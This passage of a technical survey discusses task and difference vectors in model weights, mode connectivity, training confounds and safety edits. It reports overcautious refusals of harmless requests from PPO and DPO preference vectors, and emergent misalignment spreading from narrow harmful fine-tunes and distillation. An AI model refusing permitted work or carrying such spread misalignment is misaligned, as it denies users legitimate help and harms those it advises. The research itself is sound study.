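where η is a function applied to each hidden unit separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives

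W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x),

because reordering the units before or after applying η makes no difference, and PᵀP is the identity. This is permutation symmetry. In the earlier toy network, swapping the two units left the output at 14x, but averaging the two versions gave 12x. If 14x is the correct answer, both versions have zero loss, while the network halfway between them has a squared error of 4 at x = 1. That is a loss barrier between two copies of one network.

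Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that there tend to be barriers between trained networks and copies of them with reordered neurons. Rescaling can produce barriers too. A network that outputs w₂w₁x computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (100, 0.01), but the midpoint, (50.5, 0.505), outputs about 25.5x. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this kind of symmetry in the last two layers can make the barrier arbitrarily large. Ito and colleagues found that widening networks steadily improved the merged model until it matched the originals, even without reordering.

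So a barrier is evidence of different mechanisms only after someone has ruled out these other causes. For independently trained networks, this means searching for a reordering of one network's units that matches them to the other's. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends this search to the richer symmetries of modern language and vision models, and reports meaningful interpolation between independently trained models with up to about a billion parameters.

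If models don't share an ancestor, aligning two of them before subtracting their weights may not be enough, because a typical edit involves at least three models, two to build the vector and one to receive it. Sharma and colleagues argue that the existing evidence supports only weak linear connectivity, in which each pair of networks has some reordering of neurons that connects it. Strong linear connectivity would require a single reordering of each network that connects it to all the others. They found that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, which is a hint that strong connectivity may be possible. Without it, a vector computed after aligning one pair may not fit the third model. Fine-tuning from a common ancestor avoids the search for reorderings because every copy inherits the same one.

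*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that linear mode connectivity commonly appears in two settings, between models that share an early stage of training and between models that have been aligned in this way. But shared training does not guarantee it. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes interpolation as more plausible between fine-tuned models than between independent ones, but warns that merging arbitrary fine-tunes may still fail.

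### Text classifiers with different strategies

Juneja and colleagues found many such failures, which often coincided with differences in how the models made their decisions. They studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

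"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that treats each sentence as a bag of words, ignoring word order, will tend to accept both conclusions. The diagnostic dataset HANS contains many pairs like the second, where the words overlap but the conclusion doesn't follow.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the models using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. If the loss along a line runs 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, the ordinary barrier is zero because no point is above the ends. The convexity gap is 0.1 because the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2 between the two low points. They computed these gaps from the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, without using HANS, and a clustering algorithm then divided the models into two groups. They repeated the experiment on QQP, which asks whether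 two questions mean the same thing, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Training task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary examples, accuracy (%) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MNLI | HANS word-overlap pairs, accuracy (%) | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | Ordinary examples, F1 (%) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | Questions with reordered words, F1 (%) | 43.6 | 42.4 |
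| CoLA | Ordinary examples, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from new sources, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

F1 combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its predicted matches that are correct. The CoLA scores are correlations between a model's answers and the correct answers.

The MNLI clusters differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary examples and by about 20 points on HANS. The 12 models in the smaller cluster behave like bag-of-words models. Those in the larger cluster are more sensitive to sentence structure but still get most of the HANS pairs wrong. They have a different shortcut, which is that they tend to label any complete phrase from the first sentence as true. Given "If the dog slept, the cat ran", they might label "The dog slept" as true.

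The results for the other tasks are less clear. On QQP, the gap between the clusters, relative to the spread within the larger one, is wider on ordinary examples than on the diagnostic test. Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not be the right description of the difference. On CoLA, the smaller cluster is a single model out of 48. It did better than all the others on sentences from new sources, so a model outside the main basin doesn't always have a worse strategy.

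Symmetry probably doesn't explain the barriers, because a standard alignment method found no reordering that matched the models better. The clusters were also not just a result of stopping training too early. On QQP, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster as training continued, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it.

Two other findings weaken the link between barriers and strategies. The plain distance between two models' weights also predicted which strategy they followed, so the barrier may not be the property that matters. Copies of RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size without falling into clear clusters.

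The MNLI result shows that the random seed can affect the behaviour a difference vector produces. Each of the 100 models defines a task vector with the same dataset, loss and ancestor (apart from the small final layer), but some of these vectors produce a model that largely ignores word order and others do not. A researcher who trained one model and named its vector "inference" could not tell from its ordinary test score which kind it was. Comparing vectors from several seeds would help if the researcher also ran a diagnostic test.

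### Mechanisms as shared invariances

Juneja and colleagues found different strategies in models that had trained on the same data. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built such differences in deliberately, and defined what it means for two models to share a mechanism. They treat each input as the product of several independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. A model with weights θ is invariant to interventions on attribute i if

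L(D; θ) = E over α of L(D with attribute i set to α; θ),

where D is the dataset and α ranges over the attribute's possible values. In words, scrambling the attribute doesn't increase the loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions. If one relies on shape and the other on background, they are dissimilar even if both classify every picture in the dataset correctly.

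This makes "mechanism" testable but coarse. It depends on which attributes the researchers think to vary, and it covers what affects the model's performance, not how the model computes its answer. Two models could both ignore background but recognise shapes in quite different ways and still count as similar.

To control which attribute a model learns, Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard image datasets. In the simplest case, the position of a small box in each picture revealed the correct label. In another dataset, the box's colour gave the first digit of the label's number and its position gave the second. In a third, they joined each picture to a picture of clothing that also revealed the label. Networks learn easy cues like these in preference to the objects themselves. They then tested each model with the cue present, removed or randomised, and with the cue kept but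 the picture behind it replaced.

A model trained with the cue and a model trained without it had a barrier on the straight line between them, even after alignment. They could still be joined by a quadratic curve,

θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_1 + 2t(1 − t) θ_12 + t² θ_2,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and the researchers train the extra point θ_12 to keep the loss low along the curve. The models on the curve classified the chosen dataset well but responded differently when the cue changed. A low-loss path can therefore pass from one mechanism to another.

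They also took models that relied on the cue and fine-tuned them on pictures without it. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model relied on the cue less. In one experiment, 60 per cent of the original training pictures contained the cue, and the fine-tuning set had 2,500 pictures without it.

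| Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | No cue | Cue present | Cue randomised | Picture replaced, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on data without cues, the model still chose the label indicated by the box 83.4 per cent of the time when the picture showed something else. Guessing among the ten categories would give about 10 per cent. The model had not stopped using the cues, although someone might reasonably call the resulting difference vector a "cue-removal vector" because the data contained none.

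The connectivity-based method adds two terms to the loss. The first pushes the model to where a barrier separates it from the original. The second makes its internal representations of pictures with and without the cue more alike. Using only the barrier term gave 69.4 per cent accuracy with the cue present and 68.8 per cent with it randomised, so creating a barrier was enough to remove most of the reliance on the cue. On the clothing dataset, however, the model trained with only the barrier term was 74.2 per cent accurate without the cue and 40.4 per cent accurate with it. That model had apparently learned to avoid the label that the cue indicated, so a barrier may mean that the mechanism has changed, but it doesn't show what replaced it.

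### What is proved and what is conjectured

Lubana and colleagues write in their abstract that they "demonstrate" that a lack of linear connectivity implies dissimilar mechanisms, but in the body of the paper they state this as a conjecture. The conjecture is that if no straight line of low loss connects two models, even after allowing for the architecture's symmetries, their mechanisms must differ. Their experiments with cues are consistent with this, and so are the BERT clusters.

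Two models with different mechanisms are provably always connected by some continuous path of low loss, provided that the network has more units than it needs and its activation function meets certain conditions. But that path may be curved, so the result has little bearing on whether loss stays low along a straight line between the models.

The theorem about straight lines covers a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. In that setting, if two models rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of units makes them linearly connected. For example, one attribute might separate the two categories with a single threshold, while the other needs several. The proof shows that the loss can stay at zero along the line between two models only if matching units switch on and off for the same inputs, which is impossible when the models use attributes of different complexity.

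Lubana and colleagues present the theorem as support for the conjecture that a barrier between two models implies different mechanisms, but the theorem is the converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier. The theorem would still hold if some models with the same mechanism had barriers between them, which the conjecture rules out. Lubana and colleagues also argue that models whose units switch on and off together can be linearly connected. To complete a proof of the conjecture, they would need to show that models with the same invariances always have such units, but for this they rely on experiments. The RoBERTa results are a reason for some caution, but they are not a clear counterexample because the diagnostic tests may have missed a difference between the models.

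### Connectivity without a shared concept

Even if the conjecture is true and a barrier between two models means their mechanisms differ, models with no barrier between them could also have different mechanisms. The conjecture therefore doesn't help to show that two connected models share a concept.

A simple linear model shows how this can fail. Let x₁ be 1 if a request has harmful intent and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if it contains the word "bomb". Suppose that in a particular dataset every harmful request contains the word and no harmless one does. One model decides whether to refuse with the score x₁, and another uses x₂. Both are always right. Every model on the line between them computes

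(1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂,

which is also always right on this dataset, so the loss barrier is exactly zero. But if someone asks about the history of the bomb shelter, the first model gives a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. Only one of them uses anything like a concept of harm.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that any two solutions of a linear system can be interpolated whatever their mechanisms. They consider it mostly theoretical because gradient training should learn two equally simple attributes rather than choose one. That argument applies to a model whose training data contained both attributes, but it is less convincing for difference vectors, since one team might train on data where only intent predicts the label and another on data where only the keyword does. Lubana and colleagues' theorem rules out connectivity only when the attributes differ in complexity,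 and only in the simple network they study.

Work on neuron identifiability suggests another reason why fine-tuned models may be connected. Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable when independent training runs consistently assign the same features to the same units. They study layers whose weights have the form

F + D ⊙ W,

where F and D are fixed in advance, W is what training changes, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Giving each unit different fixed weights removes permutation symmetry on paper, because swapping two units now changes the network's response to some possible inputs. It may still not matter for the inputs the network actually receives. For example, a unit that cannot see one pixel of an image may be able to infer it from neighbouring pixels, and so do the same job as a unit that can.

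The data help determine whether a barrier appears. Bürgin and colleagues trained pairs of networks with large fixed weights on artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 dimensions. Accuracy at the midpoint between the two networks' weights was 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points below the two networks' average accuracy, respectively. With more dimensions, the fixed weights gave the units more distinct roles, so the two networks were easier to average. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend matches their theory.

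They also prove a result about interpolating between two ReLU layers, assuming normally distributed inputs. If the trained part of each unit's input is at most a fraction β of the fixed part, the interpolated layer's output differs from the weighted average of the two original outputs by at most a constant times β^(3/2), relative to the size of the fixed part. Halving β therefore reduces this bound by a factor of about 2.8. If the whole network's output is similarly close to the weighted average, the loss barrier is also small for common loss functions.

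Fine-tuning has the same form, with the pretrained weights as F and the change ΔW as the trained part. Language models are more complicated than a single layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests that two fine-tunes may be connected because both are close to the pretrained model they started from. The bound doesn't depend on what either model learned, so it would apply equally to two models fine-tuned to refuse and to a pair where one refuses and the other complies.

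### Brief peaks near the ends

Accuracy along the line between two models' weights can also rise for reasons unrelated to the behaviour a researcher is studying. Kiss and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random weights, aligned them in pairs, and found that accuracy improves near each end of the line before falling towards the middle. In networks sixteen times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other model raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average.

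The gain depended on the direction of the step. The same step towards an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step towards a random point at the same distance made almost no difference. The gain also disappeared when the researchers flipped the sign of a random half of the differences between the two aligned models. It was larger in damaged networks. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy from about 94.5 to 74.6 per cent, and a small step towards the aligned partner then recovered about 1.5 points.

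The two models in each pair had learned the same task from the same data, so the line between them doesn't represent any intended change in behaviour. But a researcher who tested a small λ would find an improvement that a matched random control didn't reproduce, and might take it as evidence that the vector represented a concept. It isn't clear whether fine-tuned language models show the same effect. A second control would be a sensible precaution. It would move the model the same distance towards another trained model, such as one fine-tuned with a different seed on data unrelated to the concept.

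## How the training objective and data enter the vector

Two training runs almost never differ only in the behaviour the researcher is studying. They also differ in data or settings, and anything that moved the weights differently in the two runs becomes part of the difference vector. The table lists common confounds, how each one enters the vector, and a control that would expose it.

| What differs | How it enters the vector | Control |
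|---|---|---|
| Topic | Training raises the probability of the topic's vocabulary and facts | Subtract a run on harmless answers about the same topic, and test on other topics |
| Answer length and style | Every token of a terse or chatty answer contributes to the gradient | Subtract a run on harmless answers of the same length and style, and measure length on unrelated prompts |
| Prompt template | The template is in every training example, so the edit may work mainly under it | Train and test with several templates |
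| Willingness to comply | Data without refusals weakens the habit of refusing anything | Subtract a run on compliant answers to harmless requests |
| Loss function | The loss determines the gradient and the curvature | Train on the same data with a second loss |
| Learning rate | A higher rate makes the vector longer and may turn it | Compare vectors at equal length, or at equal strength of the intended behaviour |
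| Number of steps | Some changes finish early in training and others late | Save checkpoints and build a vector from each |
| Adaptation method | LoRA limits the rank of the change and the layers it reaches | Repeat the run with full fine-tuning |
| Random seed | The order of examples and an adapter's starting values affect where training ends | Repeat with several seeds |

Willingness to comply is the easiest of these to overlook. In a dataset of harmful answers, the model never refuses, so the vector combines learning harmful content with a reduced tendency to refuse. Harmless data can also reduce refusals, as the handbook did in Lowet and Kurzeja's study.

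### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at zero. The first sets how readily it complies with harmful requests. The second sets how terse its answers are, with negative values making them verbose. Training on terse, harmful answers moves the parameters by (2, 1).

To remove the format component, a team trains a second copy of the model on harmless answers and subtracts the resulting weight change. This second run moves the model by (0, 1) if the harmless answers are just as terse, and by (0, −1) if they are verbose.

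| Vector | Calculation | Result | Cosine similarity with pure harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task vector | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Matched harmless run subtracted | (2, 1) − (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Unmatched harmless run subtracted | (2, 1) − (0, −1) | (2, 2) | 0.71 |

All three vectors raise harmful compliance by 2, so a control test can't distinguish them. Yet subtracting the unmatched run made the vector less pure than subtracting nothing. Comparing the three with a random vector of the same size wouldn't reveal this either, because the random vector would probably have less effect than any of them. To detect the problem, the team would have to notice that two of the edited models give unusually short answers to ordinary questions.

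Even the matched run may not be a clean baseline. If harmless data also weakens refusals, that run might move the model by (0.5, 1), and subtracting it would leave (1.5, 0). This is an improvement if the team wants the vector to represent only what harmful answers add, but not if they want it to represent the whole change in the model's readiness to help with something dangerous.

### How the vector depends on the loss

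The gradient account of task vectors describes the first steps of fine-tuning. One can also make the opposite simplification and assume that training continues until the loss reaches a minimum. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, use this to work out how a change of loss changes the vector. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the starting weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes how the loss curves. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so

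0 = ∇L(θ_start + τ) ≈ g + Hτ,

and therefore

τ ≈ −H⁻¹g.

The approximation requires a short τ and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around the starting weights. Large language models may not meet the second condition, so the formula is more useful for understanding what affects τ than for calculating it in a real model. Under the formula, training moves the weights furthest in directions where the loss is steep relative to its curvature.

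In the two-parameter example, let g = (−2, −4), with a curvature of 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second. Dividing each slope by its curvature and reversing the sign gives τ = (2, 1), as before. Gradient descent takes a curved path to this point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model is at (0.20, 0.40) after one step, (0.82, 0.92) after five and (1.76, 1.00) after twenty. The vector therefore changes from mostly format after the first step to mostly harmful compliance by the end of training. Two runs that stop at different points can leave a format component behind even if their data match. The effect may often be small in practice, since Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors get close to their final direction early in training.

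A different loss changes both g and H. Yoshida and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the original loss, with weight ρ and gradient b at the starting weights. If ρ is small, and one neglects a term that depends on the penalty's own curvature, the new vector is

τ_new ≈ τ − ρH⁻¹b.

A penalty on terse answers, with b = (0, 4) and ρ = 0.5, would change the vector from (2, 1) to (2, 0.5) even though the data are the same. A researcher would probably give both vectors the same name.

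Supervised fine-tuning and DPO differ by more than a penalty. At the start of DPO the model is identical to its reference copy, so both log-ratios in the loss are zero, and the gradient for one example is

−(β/2) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ].

For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the gradient of the DPO loss is a positive multiple of ∇log π(y_l|x) − ∇log π(y_w|x). The gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer is −∇log π(y_w|x). If the two answers share a topic and a language, those features contribute to both terms of the DPO gradient and should largely cancel, but they remain in the supervised fine-tuning gradient. Neither loss removes a feature that only the preferred answer has, such as greater length.

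*Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same kind of cancellation to find directions for steering activations. Its premise is that the gradient for a single prompt and answer reflects their wording and subject as well as the target concept, so the method gives each prompt two completions, one with the concept and one without, and averages the contrasts over many prompts. It also rescales each contrast to the same length so that one unusual example can't dominate the average.

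Reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's own high-reward answers more probable, changes the vector differently from supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that RL makes slow progress when it can update only the weights that supervised fine-tuning favours, which are those associated with the strongest directions in each pretrained matrix.

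How sparse the change looks depends on the threshold for counting a weight as changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) set it at 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the original weights. No weight in its RL runs changed by that much, and the book describes the update as many tiny shifts spread through the model. Still, if RL and supervised training mainly change different weights, their vectors for the same behaviour could have a low cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

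### Vector size, confidence and other settings

Yoshida and colleagues also show that models with nearly the same accuracy can have task vectors that behave quite differently. They fine-tuned CLIP on Ilharco and colleagues' eight image tasks and varied the training settings. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 made the task vectors five to seven times longer after the same number of steps. Separately, they used label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the right answer, and this increased the entropy (uncertainty) of the predictions by up to a factor of a thousand.

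The table gives average accuracy for the smaller of the two CLIP models they tested, before and after adding the eight vectors together.

| Training settings | Separate models (%) | Vectors added (%) | Vectors added after conditioning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.9 | 70.4 | – |
| One task with the higher learning rate | 89.3 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| Label smoothing on every task | 89.8 | 51.0 | 63.6 |

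Geometry explains much of the problem with length. Suppose two task vectors are at right angles and one is six times as long as the other. Their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the long vector and 0.16 with the short one, so the short one contributes little to the merged model. To explain the problem with low confidence, Yoshida and colleagues point to the extra term −ρH⁻¹b. Methods that reduce confidence add something like a penalty to the loss, and the resulting shift may raise the original loss when several vectors are combined.

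Their remedy, conditioning, shrinks an overlong vector to the average length of the others and then briefly trains the resulting model to reproduce the original model's outputs. For an underconfident model, it uses similar training to make the predictions more certain. Shrinking the long vector without the extra training recovered only a little of the lost accuracy. They attribute this to shrinking making the model less accurate on its own task, but the higher learning rate may also have changed the vector's direction.

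Therefore, λ = 1 is not a common unit. If one team's toxicity vector has more effect than another's at λ = 1, the first team may simply have used a higher learning rate. Confidence is harder to correct for because rescaling doesn't remove it.

A random control has to match the vector's size in each layer as well as overall. Ilharco and colleagues drew a separate random vector for each layer and scaled it to the length of the task vector in that layer. Matching each layer matters particularly for LoRA. In the runs that *What Broke & Why* describes, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did, and it left the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens to and from internal states, unchanged. A random vector spread evenly over the whole model would alter layers that the real edit did not.

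*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, often gave weight matrices strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that differed from those in the pretrained matrices. These dimensions were absent from a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on maths with a very high LoRA rank of 2,048, so low rank is probably part of the cause. Some of the structure in an adapter may therefore be unrelated to the data.

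The random seed can affect a fine-tuned model's accuracy even when everything else is fixed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models on standard language tasks with five seeds each. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 12.83). Someone comparing two vectors from one seed each could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the data.

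### Contrast vectors from reversed preferences

A contrast vector avoids many of these problems because its two training runs can differ only in the behaviour they train. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They used a public dataset of answer pairs in which people had labelled the more helpful answer and the more harmless one. They trained one copy of a model with DPO to prefer the more harmless answers, then swapped the labels and trained another copy to prefer the more harmful ones. The preference vector, φ, is the first model's weights minus the second's. They built a helpfulness vector in the same way.

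Both runs use the same prompts, answers, template, loss and settings. Their task vectors are τ⁺ = s + u and τ⁻ = s − u, where s is the shift that the runs share and u is the part that reverses with the labels. Subtracting them cancels s and gives φ = τ⁺ − τ⁻ = 2u.

Swapping y_w and y_l reverses the sign of the DPO gradient at the first step, so the two models start off in exactly opposite directions, with no shared shift to cancel. A shared shift can develop later, as the models reach regions where the loss has different slopes. Liang and colleagues found that the opposed task vectors had cosine similarities between −0.47 and −0.71, whereas exact opposites would have −1. If the two vectors are equally long and have cosine similarity c, the shared shift s makes up (1 + c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The subtraction would then remove between 14 and 27 per cent of that squared length.

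Subtracting a run with reversed labels does not cancel a confound that correlates with the labels. Suppose the more harmless answers in a dataset are mostly long refusals and the more harmful ones are short and compliant. In the two-parameter example, the first run might move the model by (−2, −1) and the reversed run by (2, 1). The difference, (−4, −2), doubles the confound along with the concept, so the proportion of format to compliance is the same as in either run alone. To remove the confound, the team would have to choose pairs whose answers are equally long, or balance the pairs so that the longer answer is preferred in half of them.

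Liang and colleagues added the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors together and tested the result on three models. They compared contrast vectors with plain task vectors from the unreversed runs. They also made contrast vectors with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of RL that uses a separate model's predictions of human preference as the reward. The harmlessness scores in the table come from a separate preference model, and higher is more harmless. The refusal score is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far each reply refused a harmless factual question.

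| Model | Harmlessness, plain DPO | Harmlessness, contrast DPO | Harmlessness, contrast PPO | Refusal, contrast DPO | Refusal, contrast PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.968 | 3.585 | 5.475 | 0.164 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.265 | 3.250 | 5.926 | 0.101 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.233 | 2.465 | 3.110 | 0.263 | 0.825 |

The contrast vectors did better than the plain ones on both harmlessness and helpfulness, but some of this advantage may come from their length. Given the cosine similarities above, and assuming the opposed task vectors are equally long, φ is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as τ⁺. With the default scaling coefficient of 1, the contrast edit would have moved the model's weights that much further. A fairer test would scale the plain vectors to the same length.

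The PPO vectors scored highest on harmlessness in every model, but they also made the models refuse most harmless questions. They would have ranked best on a control test that measured only harmlessness. These results look like an effect of the loss, but the PPO runs also used a learning rate ten times as high and one pass through the data instead of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loss's effect.

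Adding the DPO vectors can also make the model too cautious. When asked how to design realistic escape methods for a game about robbing a shop, the model with both DPO vectors added replied that "you cannot design a game which involves any form of cruel behaviour". Because the robbery was fictional, this reply is closer to a general tendency to refuse than to an understanding of harm.

### What agreement across seeds can establish

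Liang and colleagues repeated the DPO runs with three random seeds, and the resulting contrast vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.979. They take this as evidence that the method finds "stable, well-defined preference directions". The high similarity rules out the seed as an important source of variation, but any confound in the labels is the same for every seed, so its effect on the vectors would be just as stable.

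With PPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the four kinds of plain vector had average similarities between 0.87 and 0.93 across seeds, but the contrast vectors averaged only 0.257 for helpfulness and 0.208 for harmlessness. Liang and colleagues suggest that PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward. If noise from the seed is independent and equally large in the two opposed runs, nearly 90 per cent of a plain vector's squared length is a shift that both runs share, and only about 2 per cent is a reproducible effect of the preference. Opposite rewards would then have moved the weights in almost the same direction, and the plain vectors' consistency across seeds would mostly reflect the effect of PPO.

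*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of publicly released maths models trained by RL from the same base. The two updates in each pair were nearly at right angles in every layer, which the paper attributes partly to the randomness of RL. But the models also differed in their training data and settings. The plain PPO vectors show that RL runs can produce closely matching updates when only the seed changes, so the differences in data and settings may explain more of the low similarity than randomness does.

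Similarity between vectors for different concepts is also hard to interpret. The helpfulness and harmlessness contrast vectors had cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.40, and Liang and colleagues suggest that the two goals partly agree. But people labelled the same dataset for both goals. When they preferred the same answer for both, that pair pushed both vectors in the same direction, whatever made the answer better. Building the vectors only from pairs on which the labels disagree would show how much of the similarity remains.

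Adding both vectors to Llama-3.2-3B gave further evidence of a shared component. The model's score for psychologically supportive answers rose from −4.57 to −1.92, although neither vector came from counselling data. The edit may have made the model more considerate in general, or moved it towards answers people tend to prefer.

### What a narrow fine-tune spreads

Fine-tuning a model on bad data from one narrow domain can make it behave badly across many domains, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on dangerous medical advice may also give dangerous advice about home repairs. The effect is a useful test of the catalogue because researchers can change one part of the training and see whether the bad behaviour spreads differently.

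Many settings seem to affect how much a model learns more than where the behaviour appears. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe or sycophantic answers. They compared the rate of the behaviour in the training domain, p_in, with its rate in another domain, p_out, and found that

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For a given pair of domains, changing the learning rate, weight decay, training time or LoRA rank mostly moved models along the same line. Models that spread the behaviour less had also learned it less.

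The slope β for unsafe behaviour depended on which layers were trained. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose the rate of bad advice in the training domain rises from 50 to 84 per cent, which is one standard deviation, and the rate in the other domain starts at 20 per cent. The rate in the other domain would rise to 42 per cent with the first slope and 32 per cent with the second. Two vectors that produce the same amount of bad medical advice can therefore produce different amounts of bad advice on other subjects.

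The line only partly generalises to new models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the unsafe behaviour of a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.67, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. Still, the result supports comparing vectors at equal strength of the intended behaviour instead of equal λ.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that in most runs, broad misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow dataset fell. The researchers also varied the learning-rate schedule when training on risky financial advice, but found no meaningful example of a schedule that let the model learn the data equally well and behave better elsewhere.

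The training data affect which prompts the behaviour spreads to. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three prompt topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), and fine-tuned each model on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was more likely to be harmful when tutoring about finance than when summarising medical text. "Harmful tutoring vector" would therefore describe that model's weight change better than "harmful medicine vector".

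The spread can also depend on factors that aren't visible in the text. Askin and colleagues trained students by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every next token. This let them pair one misaligned teacher with answers written by a different misaligned model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies from students based on Qwen3-14B.

| Teacher's harmful training | Source of the answers | Medical tutoring (%) | Average over four tests (%) |
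|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring model | 65.2 | 52.8 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summary model | 61.5 | 51.7 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring model | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summary model | 8.5 | 24.5 on sports summaries; 16.4 overall |

Changing the teacher had a large effect, while changing the source of the answers had little. The first and third students trained on answers from the same model, so their difference vector would come from the teachers' probabilities, not the text.

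Ordinary fine-tuning can also pass on hidden traits. When Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on misaligned teachers' solutions to maths problems, its average rate of misaligned replies to medical and sports prompts rose from 6.7 to 25.6 per cent. If the model that wrote the harmless answers for the matched control run has the trait, the control run will also pick up some of it, and subtracting that run will remove part of the concept as well as the confound.

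One precaution is to train on text that people wrote. Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from a public forum and trained one model on the highest-voted answer to each question and another on the lowest-voted. Both models became broadly misaligned, the second more so. A plain task vector from the lowest-voted answers would therefore include an effect that the highest-voted answers also produce. Subtracting the weights of the model trained on the highest-voted answers should remove much of that effect, but the resulting vector would still reflect any difference in length or politeness between the two sets of answers.

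## Harmfulness and safety as a test case

A chat model often answers more harmful requests after fine-tuning, even when the new training data are harmless. Adding a safety vector to counter this takes little compute and usually makes the model safer, so the control claim is well supported. The specificity and concept claims are harder to judge, partly because two careful studies seem to contradict each other about how safety is organised in a model's weights.

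### Adding safety back

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their repair RESTA. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets, covering general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, computer code, and maths. They describe the outcome as

θ_tuned = θ_safe + δ_task − cδ_safe,

where θ_safe is the original chat model, δ_task is the change that the new task requires, and −cδ_safe is an unwanted step away from safety. Adding λδ_safe leaves −(c − λ)δ_safe, which vanishes if λ = c. They used λ = 0.5 throughout.

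δ_safe is the chat model's weights minus those of a copy fine-tuned on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. This definition is meant to avoid mixing helpfulness with safety. The equation therefore assumes that harmless fine-tuning damages safety along the same direction in weight space as harmful fine-tuning.

The researchers made one vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and reused each for all five tasks. The table shows the average percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The 100 training questions came from their own set of 550, so the three outside sets are the better test.

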